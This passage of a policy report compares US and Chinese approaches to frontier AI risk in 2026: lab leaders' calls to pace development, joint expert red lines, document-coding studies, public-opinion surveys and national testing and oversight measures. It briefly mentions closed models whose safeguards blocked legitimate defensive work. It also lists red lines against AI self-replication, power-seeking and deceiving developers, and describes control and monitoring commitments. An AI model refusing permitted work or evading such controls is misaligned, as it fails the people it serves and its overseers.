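Altman replied the same day in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. In a longer statement on 13 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he described two ways in which AI could go catastrophically wrong. Humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or a very few people could use AI to gain extraordinary power over everyone else. He did not want any single country or laboratory to become that powerful. Kanchwala's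 *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes the post at length, including its promise that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

In May 2025, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing about competition with China that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time", and that staying ahead required regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by 30 November 2026 he was asking for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. If these statements are sincere, his position has changed more than either government's.

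Hassabis, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the idea of pacing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips the laboratories depend on, did not.

### How China limits Amodei's slowdown

Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but only by as much as their lead over China allows. If they slowed more, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". They would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies were "carefully preventing", he argued, and if they avoided those risks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

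If American laboratories are six months ahead, under Amodei's rule they can spend up to six months on extra safety work. After that they must speed up again or let Chinese models overtake theirs. If export controls stretched the lead to a year, they would gain another six months. Amodei therefore treats measures that hold China back as part of making AI safe. Parekh (2026) concluded in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that "the safety agenda and the export-control agenda are now the same agenda." According to Parekh, Amodei wants Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling, distillation and the theft of model weights.

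Amodei does not rule out agreements with Beijing. Parekh lists four that he considered, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thinks feasible
- testing before release under a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles, which he puts at the edge of what is possible
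- a full pause, which he thinks unlikely any time soon

Amodei (2026) held to this position in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he praised the incident channel the two governments had agreed to set up, and restated his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

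Two critics attacked this part of the plan within a week of the first essay. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked what it means to lead in AI. He argued that one country may have the best model while the other has more factories, drones and engineers, and that a better benchmark score does not give a country the capacity to build aircraft. He also thought Amodei contradicted himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. That objection is weaker, because Amodei allows for both outcomes and says that either would be bad. Bauschard's question about the lead is harder to answer, because the length of the permitted slowdown depends on the lead, which nobody has defined.

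In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objected that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China do not worry about alignment. Shultz also disputed the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks. Amodei's own essay supports this second objection, because its main example of misaligned AI is an American company's system, and Amodei writes that similar incidents have happened across the industry.

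Amodei's condition also gives China little reason to take part. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The first Chinese reactions were hostile. The foreign ministry spoke of fear-mongering, and China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to a headline in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

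Altman's post is easier to reconcile with cooperation than Amodei's position is. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quoted Altman's sentence on "American competitive pressure" beside Amodei's warning, as evidence that both men feel pressed by Chinese competition. But Altman's sentence does not mention China and could refer to rivalry among American companies. Either way, Altman rejected competition as an excuse for recklessness, while Amodei treated competition with China as the limit on how far to slow down.

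### The Security Council briefing

Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day before Xi's visit to the White House. "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone," Amodei said, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). He proposed that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on AI-made biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which undercuts the common claim that companies cannot leave the race.

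Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Council a different account of the July attack. He said that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open model from China. He thinks the greater danger is that a few companies and countries will control AI. Pakistan's foreign minister similarly warned that governments must not use safety as a reason to deny others technology. Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July.

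Yoshua Bengio told the Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Xi spoke of human control at the White House the next day. He had used almost the same phrase in Shanghai in July, so Roytburg's suggestion that he borrowed it from Bengio is unlikely to be right. Bengio also asked for more than Xi did, since "demonstrably" would oblige developers to prove that they have control.

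### Chinese laboratory heads

Xiao sees "a similar consensus" emerging in China, but her account of what Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai said is second-hand and gives no quotations, dates or venues. It is evidence that both men take AGI and safety seriously, but it does not show that they fear the same things as Amodei. Earlier remarks by Chinese laboratory heads and their colleagues suggest that they agree with their American counterparts about where the technology is going and differ more about what to do.

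Chinese laboratory heads, like their American counterparts, expect AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that it might take two, five or ten years, but would come within our lifetimes. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a starting point towards the final goal of superintelligence.

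When Chinese laboratory heads and researchers discussed the dangers of AI, they often began with its effects on society. At a state-sponsored internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten many jobs within a decade and thought technology companies should warn the public. Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai laboratory MiniMax, told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that AI would not be monopolised by a few organisations, as Altman and Delangue fear it will be.

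At a conference on AGI in Beijing in January 2026, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI acknowledged that AGI might threaten people, but argued for continuing to develop it because giving up would limit what human civilisation could achieve. Amodei also thinks the benefits are too great to forgo, but he concluded that development should slow down.

Chinese developers also tend to see themselves as behind. At the same conference, Tang warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, despite the success of Chinese open models. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Kimi K3 came out months later, and Chinese developers may have become more confident since. Still, developers who believe they are behind have more to lose from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current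 position.

Liang and Amodei disagree most directly about restrictions on chip exports to China. In the July 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He also estimated that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Amodei considers the restrictions a success and wants the time they provide to be used for safety work. Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* reports that at Davos in January 2026 he compared selling such chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The two could therefore agree about the technical dangers of AI and still disagree about export controls, a policy that matters greatly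 to both of their companies.

### Texts that scientists signed together

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on more than the company heads have. Since October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers, among them Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. Each meeting has produced a joint statement, and four of them show how the demands developed:

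| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers |
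| Venice, September 2024 | States should prepare together for AI emergencies, require developers to demonstrate safety, and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances before deployment, states should agree on red lines that others can verify, and researchers should work on systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing statement included a limit on self-improvement two and a half years before Amodei proposed limiting its speed. The signatories in Venice asked for work on verification, which both Amodei and Bengio now treat as essential. The scientists reached these positions together and did not make them conditional on either country being ahead.

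The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, has broader support but calls for less. More than 100 people contributed, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They divided safety research into three parts: assessing the risks of systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them once they are in use. They also looked for subjects on which even rivals gain by sharing results. A company or government can support all of this without delaying any model, which helps explain why so many people could agree.

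These statements, like the Bletchley Declaration, are joint texts, so they are better evidence of shared views than separate speeches are. But the participants chose to attend meetings about AI safety, and several of them attend repeatedly. The statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on specific limits, but not how many of their colleagues would, and no signatory can bind a government.

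### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics often reply that laboratory heads gain from alarm. A model that might end the world sounds like a valuable product, and talk of a race with China helps a company argue for lighter rules, public money or limits on its foreign rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a careful version of this argument about Amodei. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, so it would lose less than they would if everyone slowed down. It had also had two profitable quarters in a row and was about to go public. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, and objected mainly to letting the industry police itself.

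Roytburg also noted that requiring extensive testing, verification and coordinated pacing would favor the few rich companies that can most easily afford them. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models, so such rules would also burden some of their open-model competitors.

The best reply to the claim that these warnings are marketing comes from people who have left the industry. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". According to Coxon, executives express more fear in private than to the press. If the fear were a sales technique, one would expect the opposite. Bengio and Hinton, who do not run AI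 companies, have given similar warnings for years.

Coxon's testimony supports the view that the laboratory heads' fears are sincere, but in the same posts he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Someone can sincerely fear a technology and still build it for money, or because he thinks others would build it worse.

Self-interest affects some of Amodei's claims more than others. Outsiders also investigated the July incident he describes, so readers do not have to rely on his word. His case for chip controls deserves more suspicion, because the controls hold back companies that compete with his. But Anthropic gave up customers for the same policy in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China and other restricted regions, which is some evidence against that suspicion.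 The dissenters have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips under the slowdown that Huang opposes.

### Influence on policy

American company heads have unusual access to the president. Altman, Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the state dinner for Xi on 24 September. Trump's post that morning about leaving AI alone suggests the warnings of the previous two weeks had not persuaded him to endorse a slowdown.

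They also lobby openly, with mixed results. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, calling access to advanced chips the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up. The administration still allowed some sales, which Amodei protested at Davos. He had more success with embedded evaluators, as the White House later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. It is hard to say who influenced whom on the incident channel. Amodei asked the Security Council for an alert system in the same week that Bessent proposed a notification mechanism to Chinese officials, but officials had almost certainly begun preparing before Amodei's speech in New York.

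In China, officials decide when to consult company heads. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting on the government's work plans in January 2025, and Xi included him in a gathering of private entrepreneurs a month later. An academic, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at the Politburo's study session on AI that April. The views of scientists like Zheng and Yao may therefore be a better guide than those of company heads to the advice Chinese leaders hear.

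Chinese executives also take a greater risk when they criticise policy. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and within two weeks the authorities had stopped the stock market listing of his company Ant Group. Nobody punished Amodei in this way for his remarks at Davos. A Chinese laboratory head who says little about losing control of AI may be unworried, or may be waiting for the Party to settle its position, and one who praises safety and human control may be repeating the official line.

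American laboratory heads campaign in public to close what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap" between companies and governments. Everyone can therefore see what they want and whether they get it. Their Chinese counterparts give advice mostly in private, so foreign observers who count public warnings will tend to underestimate how much Chinese laboratories worry.

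## Studies that compare policy documents and opinion

Wasil and Durgin collected leaders' public statements on extreme AI risks and found concern about AGI, intelligence explosions and loss of control in both countries, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Such a collection shows that the concern exists, but not how common it is, because selected quotations can make two countries sound alike. Other researchers have tried to rely less on selection, either by comparing whole sets of documents or by asking people in both countries the same questions.

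Researchers compare documents in three steps. They first set rules for which texts to include, so that they cannot pick only the ones that suit them. They then label each relevant passage with a theme from a fixed list, a process called coding. Finally, they grade how well the two countries' passages on each theme match. Each step involves judgement, and a different choice at any of them can change the result.

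### The 2025 coding study

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, coded 44 documents (30 Chinese and 14 American). They collected the texts in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. The government texts came from a public database of digital policy and from a report by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The company texts included reports on new models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and white papers by Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what institutions in each country tell people at home. They also left out state and provincial rules.

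For the coding, Siddiqui and colleagues adapted AGORA, a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. AGORA labels whole documents, but they labelled single passages and allowed each one several labels. They also added two categories, dangerous capabilities and the use of AI to improve safety. The coding produced 430 quotations.

They graded overlap as strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding of a topic in both countries, moderate if it showed some shared understanding with important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

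| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure under unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; outside audits; licensing or registration; labels on AI-made content; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
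| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on what goes into a system; liability; pilot projects |

The topics where overlap was graded as strong were matters of ordinary product quality, which a regulator of cars or medicines would recognise. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, which include the dangers that Amodei and *Qiushi* wrote about in 2026. It was weak on liability and disclosure, which help determine who pays for a failure and who must be told about it.

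The mix of sources also affects what the grades mean. About 85 per cent of the American quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while almost half of the Chinese quotations came from companies. So on some topics the study compares the American government with Chinese companies, and a match between them is weak evidence that the two governments agree.

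### From wording to score

The passages on biological and chemical weapons, which the researchers put under dangerous capabilities, illustrate how they arrived at a grade. Biden's order called for an assessment of how much AI would add to someone's ability to develop such weapons, compared with what the internet already offers, and weighed that danger against AI's value for defence. On the Chinese side, an early 2024 safety standard from TC260 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons. CAICT, a state-linked think tank, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in its tests of AI models.

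They then compared the passages and found that CAICT treated hazardous chemicals as a matter of "content security", in a subcategory for breaches of the law that also covered gambling and pornography. A tester following CAICT would check whether a model produces forbidden text, while one following Biden's order would check whether it makes a novice better at building a weapon. A model could pass the first test but fail the second if it helps a beginner fix a failed laboratory procedure without ever naming a banned substance.

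Siddiqui and colleagues still judged the overlap on these weapons to be "quite strong", because institutions in both countries had named the same danger. They found some common ground on cyberattacks but little Chinese recognition of AI persuasion as a dangerous capability. Some Chinese texts mentioned model autonomy, self-replication and evasion of human control, but American texts discussed them far more widely. They therefore judged the overlap across the whole category to be moderate.

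Another team could reasonably have graded it lower, since the tests measure different things. Two of the researchers graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not report how often they disagreed, so it is hard to know how much the grades depend on the graders.

The grades cover only the first half of 2024, and both governments' texts in this example soon changed. TC260 removed the mention of chemical and biological weapons from a later draft of its standard, and Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Neither change proves that a government stopped worrying about these weapons. To measure convergence, someone would have to apply the same scheme to documents from 2026 and compare the results.

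### Four proposals for dialogue

Siddiqui and colleagues used their results to propose four sets of talks:

- The two governments would discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, and how to keep advanced models away from nonstate actors.
- Technical experts would work on standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, limited to the safety of commercial products.
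- The companies that already cooperate on labelling AI-made content would bring in Chinese companies or set up a separate dialogue with them.
- Scholars and scientists would meet unofficially to compare newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain computing threshold and using AI to test other AI.

The governments' talks would therefore cover a subject with only moderate overlap, while technical experts would handle reliability, where overlap was strong. This division is sensible because agreeing on product standards needs little diplomacy. The researchers also warned that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Keeping models from nonstate actors was later the aim Bessent gave for official talks in May 2026.

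### The claim of an "essential convergence"

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report from the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, makes the bolder claim that governments as different as those of the United States, China, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates are adopting complementary approaches to the most severe risks, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026). The report names four such risks: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control.

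The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which co-hosted the report's launch on 6 July, republished a Forbes opinion article about it, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The article describes three areas of practical agreement. Governments are starting to define the most powerful models by the computing used to train them, at a threshold of around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. They want developers to test these models for dangerous capabilities before release and report serious incidents quickly.

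The article's American evidence includes a draft bill in Congress, a voluntary federal testing scheme and state laws in California and New York. Its Chinese evidence includes a framework from a standards committee and another from a laboratory in Shanghai. These texts differ greatly in legal force. Siddiqui and colleagues would have excluded the state laws, because a state legislature does not speak for the country.

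The report is also partly a proposal. It has chapters on regulating developers, the leverage of countries that buy AI, and a global compact, but none on how its researchers chose or coded their texts. Sundeep Waslekar, the report's principal author, said at the launch that countries "can agree" on the computing threshold, according to ICT4Peace. That is a prediction about diplomacy, and researchers who hope for a compact have reason to look for agreement.

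Of the four shared risks, mass manipulation has the weakest case for agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues found limited Chinese concern about AI persuasion as a dangerous capability, although Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can mobilise the public. Chen Yixin put "cognitive war" by hostile forces first on his list, while Trump's Action Plan recommended that the federal standards agency delete references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. Both governments want protection from manipulation, but they disagree about who is doing it and who the targets are. The case for agreement is much stronger on cyberattacks and on terrorists obtaining weapons.

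### When the same word has different neighbours

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) uses semantic network analysis, which focuses less on whether a topic appears in a set of texts than on which concepts occur together. If "safety" usually appears near "testing" and "innovation" in one country's documents, and near "social stability" in another's, the word probably serves a different purpose in each.

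The study covers official American, Chinese and European texts from 2023 to 2025. American texts treat AI mainly as a system to optimise within a market, while Chinese texts treat it as part of the infrastructure of society, which the state manages as a whole. The study concludes that the governments use similar terms but differ more deeply over what they think they are governing.

If the two governments have different ideas of what AI is, that is a good reason to distrust a simple count of the terms they share, but a weaker reason to expect cooperation to fail, because they could still run the same test on a model and exchange the results.

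A mention is also weak evidence of priority. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) covers 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, and finds that most documents that mention a given risk discuss it only in limited detail. A coder who counted only mentions would give a passing reference the same weight as a detailed order to an agency. Even a detailed order might go unenforced, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged that documents may not capture how officials carry out a policy.

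### Asking both publics the same questions

Surveys that ask Americans and Chinese the same questions find that Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports the results, including Chinese data that Ipsos supplied. One question asked whether people agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45 per cent of Americans, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. China was also among the countries where people were most excited about AI, and fewer than half of Chinese respondents said it made them nervous.

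In 2026, Americans were still more likely to call AI's current effect on society negative (35 per cent) than positive (10 per cent), though most thought it mixed, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG found a similar gap in the workplace when they surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 80 per cent of Chinese employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in it was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly, and between 40 and 48 per cent trusted it.

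These questions concern AI products and AI at work. Someone can enjoy a translation app and still fear superintelligence, so Chinese enthusiasm does not show that people in China dismiss extreme risks. In the Asterisk essay, Zilan Qian doubts that the answers show simple optimism. Many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and she argues that optimism and fear can look identical from outside in such a population. People may embrace AI because they fear being left behind.

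The Melbourne survey was online, and online surveys in emerging economies tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people. The researchers say the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. Those controls help, but they do not correct for the excess of city residents, and villagers who answer online surveys may differ from other villagers.

### Regulation and trust

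Support for regulation seems to be broad in both countries, though the best Chinese figures come from an elite group. Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024) covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Eighty per cent thought AI would do more good than harm, yet 85.3 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. For comparison, they cited one American poll from November 2022 in which 82 per cent supported government regulation, and another from January 2023 in which 55 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI.

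The two American polls took place within about two months of each other, but their results differ by 27 points. The second asked about a specific kind of body, and people often support an idea less once they hear who would carry it out. When results vary this much within one country, a gap of a few points between American adults and Chinese students is not evidence that their views differ.

Questions about trust have the same problem. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI *responsibly*, the lowest share of any country in the chart. In a Pew Research Center survey the same spring, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*. The Ipsos chart has no figure for China.

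A Chinese figure would need careful reading anyway. Respondents in China who say that the government should not regulate AI, or cannot be trusted to, are criticising the authorities and cannot be sure of staying anonymous, so some will give the safe answer. Asking whether AI saves time carries less risk, so the Chinese results on everyday use are probably more reliable than those on government.

### What Chinese respondents fear

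Xiao Qian's centre at Tsinghua, CISS, asked more directly about extreme risks in the survey for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), which she co-wrote. Researchers collected 2,000 valid online responses in July and September 2025, with quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated how much each of 17 challenges threatened China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

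| Challenge | Average score | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | 44% |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 3.21 | 42% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled AGI and superintelligence becoming a reality | 2.86 | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25% |
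| Terrorism | 2.63 | 23% |

Uncontrolled AI came thirteenth of the 17 but scored higher than nuclear war, so these respondents were concerned about it, though less than they were about the United States. They also rated an American-style technology blockade above any danger from AI itself, which matches the weight Chinese officials give to export controls.

The question was about threats to China, not to humanity, and Tsinghua asked only Chinese people, so there is no American score to compare. The poll also came before the events of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and the essay in *Qiushi*.

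### What the experts' answers leave out

Surveys of AI researchers would be a better guide to how informed people see the danger, but the large ones include few Chinese researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk. Among those whose region was recorded, 91 were from North America and 17 from all of Asia. Even if all 17 were Chinese, the group would be too small for a reliable comparison. Pew's 2024 survey of 1,013 AI experts included only people living in the United States. It found that 73 per cent of them expected AI to improve how people work, compared with 23 per cent of all American adults. Experts and the public can differ just as much in China, so public opinion there is a poor substitute for the views of Chinese experts.

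### How each public sees the other country

Chinese respondents to the Tsinghua poll still had a low opinion of the United States in 2025, although their average rating had risen to 2.38 out of 5, from 1.85 in 2024. They gave Russia 3.49. 79 per cent agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, and 13 per cent that it wanted healthy competition. Respondents could agree with more than one statement.

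Americans and others have little faith in China as a regulator of AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 27 per cent across 25 countries trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 53 per cent for the European Union. Americans trusted the European Union (43 per cent) almost as much as their own government, and trusted China least. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults how important it was for their country to lead in AI, and whether the United States or China was more advanced. These questions measure views about competition between the two countries, so the answers cannot be compared with Tsinghua's ratings of threats.

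The Tsinghua researchers also tested how easily opinion of the United States changes. They gave some respondents a positive, negative or neutral news report about trade between the two countries, and a control group nothing to read. The control group rated the United States at 40.67 out of 100, compared with 48.05 among those who read the positive report and 35.27 among those who read the negative one. About 80 per cent of respondents said they learned about other countries from the news, which the Chinese state supervises closely. If Beijing softened its tone towards Washington, the change could therefore appear in the next poll as a shift in public opinion.

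## How each country tests and restrains its own AI

China requires companies to put a public chatbot through a security assessment before launch, while the United States has no such national rule. But Chinese assessors look mainly at the content a model produces, and neither government requires developers to test for the catastrophic abilities that Amodei and *Qiushi* described in 2026. In both countries, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to limit those abilities.

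### The American orders of June 2026

On 21 May 2026, the day Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI, he postponed it indefinitely. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, attributed the delay to lobbying by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, among others. Twelve days later, Trump signed an order that lets companies choose whether the government tests their models.

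A legal briefing on Mondaq linked the order to concern about Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's 5.5 Cyber. In September Chen Yixin named the same two models as dangers to China.

Most of the firm duties in the White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, the text of the order, fall on federal agencies:

- Within 30 days, the military and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, had to give priority to defending government networks.
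- Within 30 days, the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. AI companies could join if they wished.
- Within 60 days, a group of agencies had to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- The same agencies had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.
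- The Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Trump added that the section on testing does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. The classified test covers only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered model.

Three days later Trump signed *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the armed forces, the intelligence services and other national security agencies to get the most advanced commercial models to their staff "without delay". They must also ensure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllable here means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. This is more specific than Xi's "always under human control", because a tester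 could check whether the monitoring and correction work. Trump gave the NSA and the intelligence services 120 days to propose standard ways of testing AI.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. That is a fair reading of the testing passage, although the memorandum is mainly meant to speed up adoption. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. This is meant to keep suppliers from cutting off the armed forces, but it could make a dangerous model harder to withdraw, because a developer that discovered a serious fault would need the government's help to switch off its own model.

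The memorandum affects companies mainly as suppliers. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Help protecting models from theft and distillation is only for "willing" companies.

### "Morally binding" commitments

The voluntary testing scheme was ready in August, but the White House kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described the scheme from the accounts of people familiar with the process. It covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, though officials had not clearly defined what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Open-weight models appear to be excluded. During the review, a company may have to limit its own employees' use of the model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing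 AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had still not published the text, so outsiders cannot check which models should go through the review.

On 29 September, after the summer's hacking incidents, Trump and six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, set out the four steps. Each company would:

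1. adopt internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
2. give staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems
3. hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work
4. set up a committee of its board to review the internal and external reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no penalty for breaking it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

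Görgen (2026) objected in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. This is the accord's main weakness. A company's directors have a duty to the company, and they may learn of a danger that nobody outside has the right to know about. Görgen also described a standards body of their own that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hope to launch by early 2027.

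The administration has since made the accord a little easier to check. On 3 December its AI task force and the companies set deadlines for the accord's four goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor calling it a "nonbinding accord". Missing a deadline would therefore be embarrassing but not illegal. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

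The binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from states. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is almost identical. It requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. Both laws cover weapons assistance and loss of control, but they let each company set its own thresholds, so the plan a company must follow may not be strict.

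### China's rules and guidance

China's main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures of August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before launch. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper by researchers mostly at Chinese universities, the company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately reliable. The standard with 31 risks, which the China Media Project examined, spells out how to test for this. As the paper acknowledges, these rules mainly address content and ordinary security.

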